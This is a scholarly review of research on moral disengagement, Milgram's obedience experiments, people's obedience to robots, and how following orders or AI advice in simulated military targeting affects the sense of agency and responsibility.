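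Dahl and Waltzer's deeper objection is to Bandura's definition of moral disengagement. They argue that, in practice, he calls people disengaged when they break a moral principle and don't feel as bad as they should. Only a moral judgement can settle how bad someone should feel. They mention a study by McAlister, Bandura and Owen that counted people as disengaged for saying that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. By that measure, a person who defends the Allied landings on D-Day is morally disengaged.

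They make a similar point about jurors in death-penalty cases. Bandura accuses these jurors of displacing responsibility when they say they answer for following the court's instructions and not for the death, but his accusation assumes a particular view of what jurors ought to answer for. An analyst who says she is responsible for her assessment but not for the strike may be making an excuse or describing her job correctly, and a questionnaire can't settle which. In his published response, Bandura complains that proponents of theories centred on moral reasoning rarely measure what people do. That is a fair criticism of his rivals, but it doesn't answer the objection about definition.

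The best evidence that weakened responsibility can come before the harm is a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson. Volunteers supervised people solving problems and punished poor performance with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Some volunteers set the strength of the shocks individually, while others set it as a group. The experimenters also described the people being punished in humanising, neutral or animal-like terms. Volunteers chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, and even stronger ones when the victims had also been dehumanised.

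The researchers changed the arrangement before they measured the behaviour, so the difference can't be a story that the volunteers made up afterwards. But someone who sets a shock jointly does have less influence over it than someone who sets it alone, so part of the effect may come from volunteers correctly estimating their own contribution. The task also differs from work in a targeting cell, because the volunteers were deciding how hard to punish, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether a claim about a building is true.

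Researchers also disagree about whether drone crews are morally disengaged. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, drew on interviews with 72 members of the British community that flies the Reaper, an armed drone. Crews had regularly refused shots that might kill civilians, and he took the trauma among them as a sign that their consciences were working. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, replied that soldiers can be morally engaged in their mission but disengaged in the killing it requires. One operator had told Lee that Islamic State fighters were "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of their atrocities. Bandura saw this as dehumanisation, while Lee considered it a legitimate moral comparison.

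Bandura had already listed having to switch conscience on and off each day among the causes of drone pilots' stress. If a calm pilot has disengaged and an anguished one is suffering from the strain of disengaging, it is hard to see what a pilot could feel that would count against the theory. A fairer test would require researchers to predict in advance how engaged and disengaged crews would differ, and to ask crews how far a strike was their own doing before anyone told them whom it had killed.

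## Do people obey a machine as they obey a human authority?

Cummings expects some users to treat a computer as a legitimate authority, and she draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to show what such an authority can get people to do. Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. Each volunteer believed he was helping with a study of punishment and learning. He played the "teacher", and an actor played the "learner", who usually sat in the next room, wired to electrodes. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and pressed a switch on a shock generator after every mistake. The 30 switches went up in steps of 15 volts to 450, with labels ranging from a slight shock to "danger" and finally XXX. The learner received no shocks, but in most versions the teacher could hear him cry out and demand to be released.

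When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Researchers count a teacher as obedient if he continued to 450 volts. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 did.

### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, though textbooks usually mention only a handful. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to the maximum of 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the maximum, so most did not obey to the end. The rate depended heavily on how the experiment was arranged.

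| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, audible | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch, volunteer only reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions and goes | 15 of 40 |
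| Teacher chooses the shock level freely | 1 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves, having put a fellow volunteer in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves, and a fellow volunteer only suggests shock levels | 4 of 20 |

Obedience was highest when the volunteer had an indirect part in the harm. He read out the words while an actor posing as another "teacher" gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues surveyed mentioned this version. The result matters here because most people in a targeting process, such as the analyst and the lawyer, contribute to an attack that somebody else carries out. But it comes from a single group of 40 people, who may have stayed for more than one reason. A volunteer who isn't at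 the switch may feel the shocks aren't his doing, or he may think objecting would achieve little.

In Milgram's laboratory, volunteers obeyed less when the victim was closer to them and when the experimenter was further away. An officer who approves strikes from a headquarters is far from the victims and close to his superiors, the combination that favoured obedience in those experiments.

Milgram came closest to putting a machine in charge when the experimenter left recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 people obeyed them to the end, compared with 25 of 40 when he stayed in the room. But the recording still conveyed a man's orders, so the result shows how people act when a human authority is absent and gives little evidence about whether they would accept a machine as an authority.

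All these figures are rough. Milgram devised many versions as he went along, and none had more than 40 people. Haslam and colleagues add that many volunteers seem to have doubted the set-up, and that tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts.

### Why did they obey?

In his 1974 book, Milgram settled on the *agentic state* as his explanation for obedience. In this state, people who can act autonomously come to see themselves as someone else's instrument, and so don't feel fully responsible. This explanation bears most directly on the moral buffer because it treats obedience as a case of displacement of responsibility.

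Milgram also asked volunteers afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves (Grzyb and Dolinski 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*). Those who had refused to go on held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. The obedient volunteers thus shifted some responsibility to the experimenter, but much less than one would expect from people who saw themselves as mere instruments. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that volunteers may have blamed themselves more on reflection than they had while pressing the switches. They may be right, and experiments by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, in which people give real shocks on orders, come closer to measuring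 what people experience as they act.

Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of the synthesis) and Stephen Reicher developed the main rival explanation, *engaged followership*, which holds that people continue because they identify with science and believe the experiment is worth doing. Someone in an agentic state feels that the experimenter is responsible for the shocks, while an engaged follower can accept responsibility himself and think he is right to give them.

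Supporters of engaged followership point to the four prompts. The early ones are closer to requests, and they generally worked. Only the last is an unmistakable order, and volunteers who got that far refused, which would be surprising if they were simply obeying orders. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from a professor can sound like an order, and that the last prompt, which told people they had no choice, contradicted an earlier promise that they could leave at any time.

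Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, tried to settle part of the dispute. Forty male students tested a computer-generated learner and gave him "shocks", while 20 others read out the same words with no learner present. Those with a learner stressed the correct answer more as they read the options, apparently to help him avoid the next shock, yet 34 of the 40 stayed to the end. The researchers, who include Haslam and Reicher, say this refutes Milgram's idea of an agentic state, which they understand to mean that obedient people stop noticing the victim.

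The result does count against that version of the theory, even though everyone knew the learner wasn't real. But a person can pity the learner, hint at the answer and still believe that the experimenter is responsible for the shocks. The study measured emphasis, hesitation and stress, not whom the students held responsible. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues don't claim that the result supports engaged followership, which has its own problems. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, obedience was just as high in a later experiment that presented the task as a commercial marketing test, with no science for participants to identify with.

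Grzyb and Dolinski noticed that Milgram's "teacher" never teaches the learner and only tests him. They reasoned that a participant who had done some teaching might feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes and be less willing to punish them. They recruited 80 people in Poland for a shortened procedure that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Half of them first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, and the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had taught did need more prompts from the experimenter, and that difference was statistically significant.

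This is weak support for the agentic state, because eight minutes of working together may make people like the learner as well as feel responsible for him, and the researchers didn't ask how responsible anyone felt. They suggest doing so in future studies.

Their paper also reviews a simpler explanation, that people obey because defying someone to his face is embarrassing. In the versions of Milgram's experiment where a volunteer could stop without a confrontation, about 11 per cent obeyed fully on average, compared with about 55 per cent where he had to confront the experimenter. If embarrassment explains much of the obedience, people should find a machine easier to refuse, because it can't take offence.

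### Putting a robot in charge

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba in Canada found, in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, that people obeyed their robot less than they obeyed a human. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes the experiment. Volunteers did a deliberately dull task, renaming computer files, until 80 minutes had passed or they had objected five times despite being urged to go on. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or a Nao, a small, child-like humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Eighty-six per cent kept going for the person and 46 per cent for the robot, although the researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit.

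In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the Manitoba researchers describe people who stayed but argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken but had carried on anyway.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work with experiments that used different robot bodies and a robot that was openly remote-controlled. About half of the participants continued for a robot after saying that they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it appeared, and they suggest that its perceived status as an authority may matter more. If so, software without a body could also have authority, provided people think it has the standing to direct them.

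*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison with military participants. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, with a "coach" beside them or on video, and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. There was no test, and the passing scores on the screen were invented. The first four times participants asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's prompts. Haring and colleagues measured how long people kept practising between their first request and their fifth.

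Sixty civilians kept practising for about 22 minutes on average with a human coach, but for only about 10 with a Nao robot or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, adding Baxter, a robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for about 28 minutes with the human coach and between 8 and 11 with the robots. Neither military training nor a larger robot seemed to make people more obedient to a machine. But the cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the volunteers were first-years. They may have been deferring to her seniority, which would exaggerate the gap between human and robot coaches.

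The study also measured how accurately people found the vehicles, which is closer to measuring whether they checked. They were about as accurate whichever coach they had, so those who gave in to a robot didn't start clicking carelessly. But conscientious people might have spent some of the extra time practising even without being told to, and the study had no group without a coach to compare them with.

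All of these tasks are tedious and harmless. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to the electric-shock task. A professor instructed 20 people and a humanoid robot instructed another 20. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no detectable difference between them.

Groups of 20 can show that some people will follow a robot's instruction to hurt someone, but they are too small to show that people obey robots and professors equally. If 18 of 20 people (90 per cent) obeyed in each group, the true rates could still differ by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. With 18 obeying the professor, Fisher's exact test would detect a difference only if 11 or fewer obeyed the robot. The shortened procedure makes a difference even harder to detect, because nearly everyone obeys up to 150 volts. When Grzyb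 and Dolinski used it with a human experimenter in 2025, 90 per cent of the people who only tested the learner finished. A robot could therefore have much less authority than a professor and still be obeyed about as often.

A later study by much the same team, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), did find less obedience to a humanoid robot (63 per cent) than to a human (75 per cent). People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, whereas Haring and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy.

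The experiments suggest that people will obey a robot to a considerable extent but usually less than they obey a person, as the embarrassment explanation predicts. They provide much less evidence about responsibility, because they mainly measured how long people continued, how many finished and how well they worked. A volunteer who renames files for 80 minutes because a robot told him to may think that the robot is making him do it or that he has foolishly chosen to stay.

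### The robot or the university behind it?

The robots in these studies had no authority of their own. In Manitoba, the researchers told volunteers they were helping the engineering department test an advanced new machine. At the Air Force Academy, the experimenter introduced the coach and left the room. Haring and colleagues describe the coach's authority as delegated. A volunteer could reasonably have concluded that the university wanted him to do what the robot said.

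The behaviour of participants who thought the robot was broken suggests the same thing. People who keep obeying a machine they believe is faulty are unlikely to trust its judgement, and are more likely to be deferring to whoever put it there. The Manitoba researchers raised the possibility that participants transferred the role of authority from the robot to a person.

Two versions of Milgram's experiment fit the idea that a person with no authority of his own can get it from whoever appoints him. In one, the experimenter was called away and put a fellow volunteer, who was really an actor, in charge of the shock levels, and 11 of 20 people followed him to 450 volts. In the other, the actor had not been put in charge and only suggested higher levels, and 4 of 20 followed him. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and because a suggestion is gentler than an instruction, which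 is how Haslam and colleagues explain the low figure.

The institution doesn't have to be prestigious for people to obey. Milgram repeated his experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, where 19 of 40 people obeyed, and the synthesis found no reliable effect of the setting. The Bridgeport volunteers still had an experimenter who was plainly in charge.

Researchers could test whether the authority comes from the robot or from the people behind it by using the same robot and changing what participants are told about it. A professor could tell one group that the robot is running the study and another that it is a prototype whose instructions nobody has checked. If obedience fell sharply in the second group, the authority would have come from the professor. This matters for displacement of responsibility because people who think they are obeying the university can hold a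 human institution responsible and see the robot as only passing on its instructions.

### Three months with a robot adviser

Most robot experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to build the habitual trust that Cummings worries about. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanoid face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with the same tasks, including gathering intelligence and validating targets.

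The cadets then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. Each cadet chose once without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

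After the initial advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49 per cent) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48 per cent). These shares are almost identical, but with groups this small the true difference could be as large as about 26 percentage points in either direction. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended up back at their original answer.

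The cadets also explained their choices in writing. Never more than 8 per cent of the answers said that the cadet was simply following the adviser, and such answers were no more common with the robot than with the human. Many cadets instead said that the recommended option meant fewer deaths or, when they resisted the advice, that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Several distrusted the robot outright, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

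Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations and that the cadets did not obey unthinkingly. The cadets' explanations fit that reading, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and a cadet has good reason not to write that he did as he was told. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers asked them again, or because the advice mentioned a consideration that could have swayed them just as well in a printed leaflet.

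The study resembles targeting more than the shock experiments do, because the adviser only recommended and the cadets decided. But the cadets were choosing between values, with the consequences of each option written out, whereas a person reviewing targets mostly judges facts. She may defer to software on where a command post is but ignore its estimate of how many civilians may die.

### From orders to recommendations

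In most of these experiments, the authority tells people to do something they have already said they would rather not do. Targeting software, by contrast, nominates a building, and the approver is free to reject it. Milgram's results might seem reassuring here, since only 1 person in 40 gave the maximum shock when he chose the level himself. Haslam and colleagues found that whether the experimenter gave explicit directions had the strongest effect of any factor they examined.

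Milgram's volunteers thought they could hear someone they were hurting, and many badly wanted to stop. The experiments tested whether authority could overcome that reluctance. An approver who believes that a nominated building is a command post may feel no such reluctance, because he thinks the attack is lawful and useful. If the nomination is wrong, his mistake is more like trusting a bad map than like giving in to Milgram's experimenter. We can learn little about that kind of error from studies of obedience.

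Obedience becomes relevant again when the institution using the software puts pressure on the people who approve targets. A commander may order his staff to work through the list, set a daily quota of targets, or demand reasons for every rejection but none for an approval. The software would still only be recommending targets, but the approver would be under pressure from a human superior, much as Milgram's volunteers were. If the approver said afterwards that the system had chosen the building, he might be shifting responsibility to a machine when he had actually obeyed his commander.

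## Does acting on an order or a machine's suggestion weaken the sense of having caused the result?

Milgram asked his volunteers about responsibility after the session, when they had had time to think about how they would look. Some psychologists try to avoid that problem by studying the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an event through one's own action, while people are still acting. They measure it indirectly by asking people to judge the short interval between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when the person acted voluntarily. Psychologists call this shortening *temporal binding* or *intentional binding*.

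### One trial, step by step

A volunteer presses a key, hears a tone 500 milliseconds later, and moves a marker along a scale to show how long the gap seemed. Suppose she estimates the same gap at 350 milliseconds when she chose the key herself and 430 when someone told her which key to press. Researchers read the longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

The computer usually switches between delays of 200, 500 and 800 milliseconds, so that volunteers have to pay attention each time. Researchers drop anyone whose estimates don't rise with the true delay. A single estimate means little because some people favour high numbers and others low ones, so most studies compare each person's estimates across conditions.

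Temporal binding fails as a method if the effect comes more than about four seconds after the action. A missile fired from a drone usually takes longer than that to arrive, so researchers couldn't use the method to study a real strike even if an air force allowed it.

### Agency or only causation?

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness*, compared voluntary key presses with finger twitches triggered by a magnetic pulse to the brain. Participants perceived the voluntary presses as closer in time to the tones that followed them, and the involuntary twitches as further away. Many researchers concluded that this perceived shortening of the interval, called temporal binding, tracks agency. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, call it a valid measure and prefer it to asking people how responsible they feel, since people may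 give answers that make them look good.

Critics think temporal binding may reflect only perceived causation. A voluntary key press obviously causes the tone that follows it, and people may judge any cause and effect to be closer together in time than two unrelated events. Marc Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found temporal binding when a machine pressed the key and the volunteer only watched. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button. The effect was just as large when the volunteers did nothing as when they acted themselves, provided they saw and heard the same things.

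If the critics are right, temporal binding can't by itself show that someone feels they caused a result. But their explanation doesn't easily cover experiments on orders, because a key produces its tone just as reliably when someone else has told the volunteer to press it. If her time estimates change, something other than the link between key and tone must have changed. That could be her sense of agency or her attention, since people judge time differently when they are distracted, for instance by an instruction they have just heard.

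Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency wouldn't show how responsible people feel. An officer can feel that she herself released a weapon and still believe that her commander is responsible for the deaths.

### Acting on orders

Caspar, Haggard and two colleagues applied the method to obedience in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Volunteers took turns harming each other for a small payment, either by taking money or by giving a painful electric shock. Sometimes they chose whether to do it, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. When they were following orders, they judged the gap between the key press and the tone to be longer, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

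The shocks in these experiments were real, which removes one of the main doubts about Milgram's work, where many people may not have believed they were hurting anyone. The harm was also milder, because both volunteers had agreed to receive shocks and the victim would soon have a turn at giving them.

In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reviews her earlier work and reports that people also felt less responsible and less guilty, and had less empathy for the victim, when they were obeying. Of about 800 volunteers she had tested by then, only 27 disobeyed, six of them for reasons other than sparing the victim. Her early results therefore show how people feel while obeying, but provide little evidence about whether a stronger sense of agency would have led them to refuse.

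The lower ratings under orders may also be partly accurate. Someone who gives a shock on instruction could have refused, but she didn't choose the outcome, so she may be right to see it as less her own doing than a shock she decided on alone.

Most participants in the early studies were students, and soldiers might react differently because following orders is part of their job. In *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing* (2020), Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues compared military groups of different rank and experience. Those in lower positions showed a weaker sense of agency even when they chose freely, while officers further along in their training showed a stronger one. Training may produce this difference, but armies also select their officers, and the researchers didn't follow the same people over time. The result counts somewhat against Cummings's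 expectation that the moral buffer would affect educated officers more than junior ranks, although she was writing about machines, not orders.

A later comparison found no difference in the sense of agency between officer cadets and civilians. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* (2025) describes how Axel Cleeremans and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 cadets and 24 civilians. Participants either chose freely whether to shock someone or followed orders, both when pressing the button and when giving the command to press it. Temporal binding indicated a weaker sense of agency under orders in both roles, and it correlated with activity in several brain regions, including the precuneus and parts of the frontal lobe.

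The groups were too small to support the researchers' suggestion that people's daily environment has minimal influence on the brain processes involved. A single comparison between groups of 19 and 24 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and the stricter thresholds required for brain scans make detection harder still. Cleeremans himself notes that these cadets were training to take responsibility as officers, so the result may not apply to soldiers who only carry out orders.

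When cadets refused an order to shock a victim, their time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency than those of civilians who refused. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, which compared 53 cadets with 56 civilians they had tested earlier. The experimenter ordered 80 shocks in each run but told participants that they were free to disobey. Cadets disobeyed less often than civilians.

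This is odd if temporal binding measures how far people see their decisions as their own, because someone who spares a stranger by defying an order would seem to be making her own decision. Refusing may have been more stressful for the cadets and taken up more of their attention, which could also have changed their estimates. The two groups also had different incentives. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, while military rules required the cadets' earnings to go to charity, which gave the cadets an unselfish reason to obey.

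### Commanders, intermediaries and robots

An approver receives a recommendation and then orders someone else to act on it, so the job is partly a commander's and partly an intermediary's. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard found in *Only Giving Orders?* (2018) that both the person giving an order and the person carrying it out had a reduced sense of agency. If this holds for targeting, there may be no one in the chain who fully feels they caused the result.

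Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, looked more closely at people who give or pass on orders. They recruited 40 people in pairs for their first experiment. One member of each pair lay in a brain scanner and sent an order to an agent, who pressed a button marked "shock" or "no shock". The other sat in a nearby room with electrodes on one hand, and the first could see that hand twitch on live video. As commanders, participants decided for themselves what to order, using a human agent for 60 trials and a simple mechanical robot for another 60. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a human agent for 60 trials, 30 of which called for a shock. Participants earned five cents for each shock. A second experiment with 48 people used nearly the same setup but recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and added a test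 of temporal binding.

| Measure | Commander of a human | Commander of a robot | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks sent out of 60, first experiment | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Shocks sent out of 60, second experiment | 22.5 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Stated responsibility, first experiment | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Stated responsibility, second experiment | 76% | 86% | 56% |
| Temporal binding, second experiment | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
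| Brain scan while watching a shock, first experiment | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Extra electrical response (P3) to seeing a shock, second experiment | 5.1 microvolts | 8.5 microvolts | 5.4 microvolts |

In the first experiment, intermediaries sent about as many shocks as commanders but said they felt much less responsible for them. They could have refused to pass on the orders to shock, and ten people did refuse at least some of them. Most of the others apparently displaced responsibility onto the experimenter, seeing the result as the experimenter's doing.

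Temporal binding, however, did not differ between commanders and intermediaries. Only the second experiment measured it, because in the first the shock came up to six seconds after the key press. That experiment had 28 participants after exclusions. The measure was also less precise than usual, because participants estimated the time from their own key press to the tone, while the computer set the delay from the agent's button press. The true interval therefore included the human or robot's response time, which could have hidden a difference between the roles. The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Cleeremans and colleagues, in which commanders showed a weaker sense of agency when they were under orders themselves.

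Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether agency was equally strong or equally weak in the two roles, because nobody in this second experiment gave shocks directly.

The brain scans are hard to interpret too. Watching a shock activated areas associated with empathy for pain to a similar extent in all three roles, but only 23 people gave usable scans, enough to detect only large differences. The researchers also compared them with people from an earlier experiment who had given the shocks themselves. Those who had freely chosen to press the shock button showed more activity in some of the relevant regions than intermediaries did, and more than commanders who used a human agent. This fits the idea that passing an act along a chain dulls the response to the victim, but because the groups came from separate experiments, other differences between them could explain the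 result.

In the second experiment, commanders felt more responsible when a robot carried out their orders than when a person did, and their brains' electrical response to the victim's pain (the P3) was stronger. This is evidence against the idea that using a machine always makes people feel less responsible. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can shift some responsibility onto a human subordinate but not onto a simple robot. The evidence is mixed, because the responsibility that commanders reported hardly differed in the first experiment. The P3 also responds to anything that catches people's attention, so it may have been stronger because a robot pressing a button was more interesting to watch.

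This robot carried out decisions, whereas targeting software proposes them. Neither experiment had a machine tell the participant whether to order a shock, which would have been the closest condition to a person approving targeting software's proposals.

In the second experiment, commanders who said they felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39), and those whose estimates indicated weaker agency ordered more (0.44). A strong sense of responsibility may have led people to order fewer shocks. But participants rated their responsibility at the end of each block, so those who had ordered many shocks also had more reason to play down their part.

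### When automation does more of the work

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used temporal binding to study volunteers in a flight simulation with varying levels of automation. According to Salatino and colleagues, the volunteers' sense of agency weakened as automation increased, both in their time estimates and in what they said.

Both sides of the dispute over temporal binding would have predicted this result. When automation takes over more of a manoeuvre, the pilot's key press contributes less to it, so her time estimates may reflect a correct perception of cause and effect. But a moral buffer requires that she feel less responsible than her part in the decision warrants.

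Other experiments suggest that the amount and kind of help matter. Coyle and colleagues (2012) found that a computer could help people point and click on a screen without taking away their sense of control, but only up to a certain level of assistance. Zanatto and colleagues (2021) found that automation reduced the sense of agency and suggested that mental workload may contribute. If so, the effect on targeting staff would be hard to predict, because software that relieves them of some work may also bring them many more targets to review.

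### Cadets with a machine adviser

Salatino and colleagues tested a situation closer to targeting in their pilot experiment with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators and looked at a grid that represented a radar display. A white square was an enemy, and each light grey square was a group of ten allied soldiers. If a cadet didn't attack an enemy, five allies would die, but an attack might kill allies standing too close.

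The machine gave three levels of help. The lowest marked the area of danger around the enemy. The middle level added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies, and the highest replaced the scale with a recommendation to attack or not, based on expected deaths. For example, if 20 allies each had a 30 per cent chance of dying in an attack, the expected loss was six, compared with five deaths without an attack, so the machine advised against attacking.

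After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the least help to 72 at the middle level and 59 with a recommendation. Even 59 is well towards the responsible end of the scale, so the cadets still saw the decisions as theirs. But they felt less responsible with more help even though their decisions barely changed. They picked the option with the lowest expected losses 94 per cent of the time with the least help and 96 per cent with a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

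Temporal binding didn't change with the level of help, but it did differ between types of trial. Cadets underestimated the delay by about 119 milliseconds on average when an attack put allies at risk, compared with about 146 when there was no moral conflict, which would mean they had a weaker sense of agency in the hard cases. Salatino and colleagues advise caution because a flaw in their program may have left the three delays unevenly spread across the types of trial. If the hard cases included more of the long delays, the estimates would have been longer regardless of the cadets' sense of agency.

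In the main experiment of *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets again decided as drone operators whether to attack, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally hard cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

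Both AIs lowered cadets' sense of responsibility, which makes it less likely that the cadets were only looking for an excuse to kill. The aggressive AI should have been more useful for that purpose than the conservative one. But responsibility for holding fire can also be a burden when allies may die as a result, and a cadet could shift that responsibility to the conservative AI.

In the main experiment, temporal binding indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally hard trials, the opposite of the pilot result. The flaw in the pilot may explain the reversal, or the two versions of the task may have affected cadets differently. Until someone repeats the main experiment, its result is weak evidence that hard moral choices strengthen people's sense of having caused the results of their acts.

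### Why the two measures may disagree

In the main experiment, cadets said they felt less responsible when they had an AI than when they had none. Their implicit agency was higher in hard cases than in easy ones. These findings come from different comparisons, so they don't conflict, and together they don't show that cadets felt less responsible while unconsciously feeling more in control.

The pilot is a better example of the two measures disagreeing, because both compared the same three levels of help and only stated responsibility changed. Temporal binding may also have changed, but too little to detect with 31 cadets. The researchers also suggest that the three levels may have been too similar to affect this implicit measure.

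The measures also seem to concern different things. The machine's help changed where the idea came from, but at every level of help the cadet pressed the same key to confirm his choice and heard the same kind of tone. A measure tied to the keypress and its immediate effect might well stay the same, while a question about responsibility would prompt him to think about the whole decision, including the advice. Synofzik and colleagues (2008) draw a similar distinction between a basic feeling of agency and a judgement of agency, which also takes account of context and other people's actions. Researchers disagree about how closely the two are linked. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) concluded that they probably depend on different processes, but Imaizumi and Tanno (2019) found that temporal binding and people's explicit sense of agency went together.

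The tone was also a poor substitute for the result of an attack. In Caspar's shock experiments with temporal binding, the tone sounded as the victim's hand twitched. In the pilot, it followed the cadet's decision even when he chose not to attack, and he never learned whether anyone had died, so his estimate could show at most that he felt he had caused the tone.

Self-reported responsibility also has weaknesses. A cadet who rates himself after a block without advice and again after a block with it can guess what the researchers are interested in and may answer accordingly. His training could instead lead him to claim more responsibility, since officers learn that they answer for their decisions. Still, a moral buffer affects how people see their part in what happened, so a direct question about responsibility is more relevant here than an estimate of time.

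### Time pressure and bad advice

A rushed officer might rely more on the machine and feel less responsible for the result. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested this with 36 Belgian cadets and officers. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack, with or without AI advice. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 to 100.

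The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small, whereas in the pilot a recommendation had lowered the average by about 25 points. The way the researchers asked for ratings may explain some of the gap. The pilot's cadets gave one rating for a whole block, and the most obvious thing about a block was whether it included the machine. In this study, participants rated each decision separately, with its consequences in front of them.

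The only difference Salatino and colleagues report in how often people attacked was between types of scenario. Their results therefore don't show that haste leads to over-reliance, although the researchers suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure support that idea.

The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* addresses over-reliance more directly, because its AI sometimes made obviously wrong suggestions. Cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with more or less time and with or without the AI. Before the experiment, five expert officers assessed 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as the importance of the target and the risk to civilians. The AI made participants more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choices it recommended. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure didn't make this worse.

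That result is evidence of automation bias, because participants followed advice they had enough information to reject. They felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when they were short of time, but they didn't follow bad advice more often when rushed. If feeling less responsible directly caused people to check less, they should have followed bad advice more often under time pressure. But the drop in felt responsibility may have been too small to affect how much they checked, so this is only weak evidence against a link.

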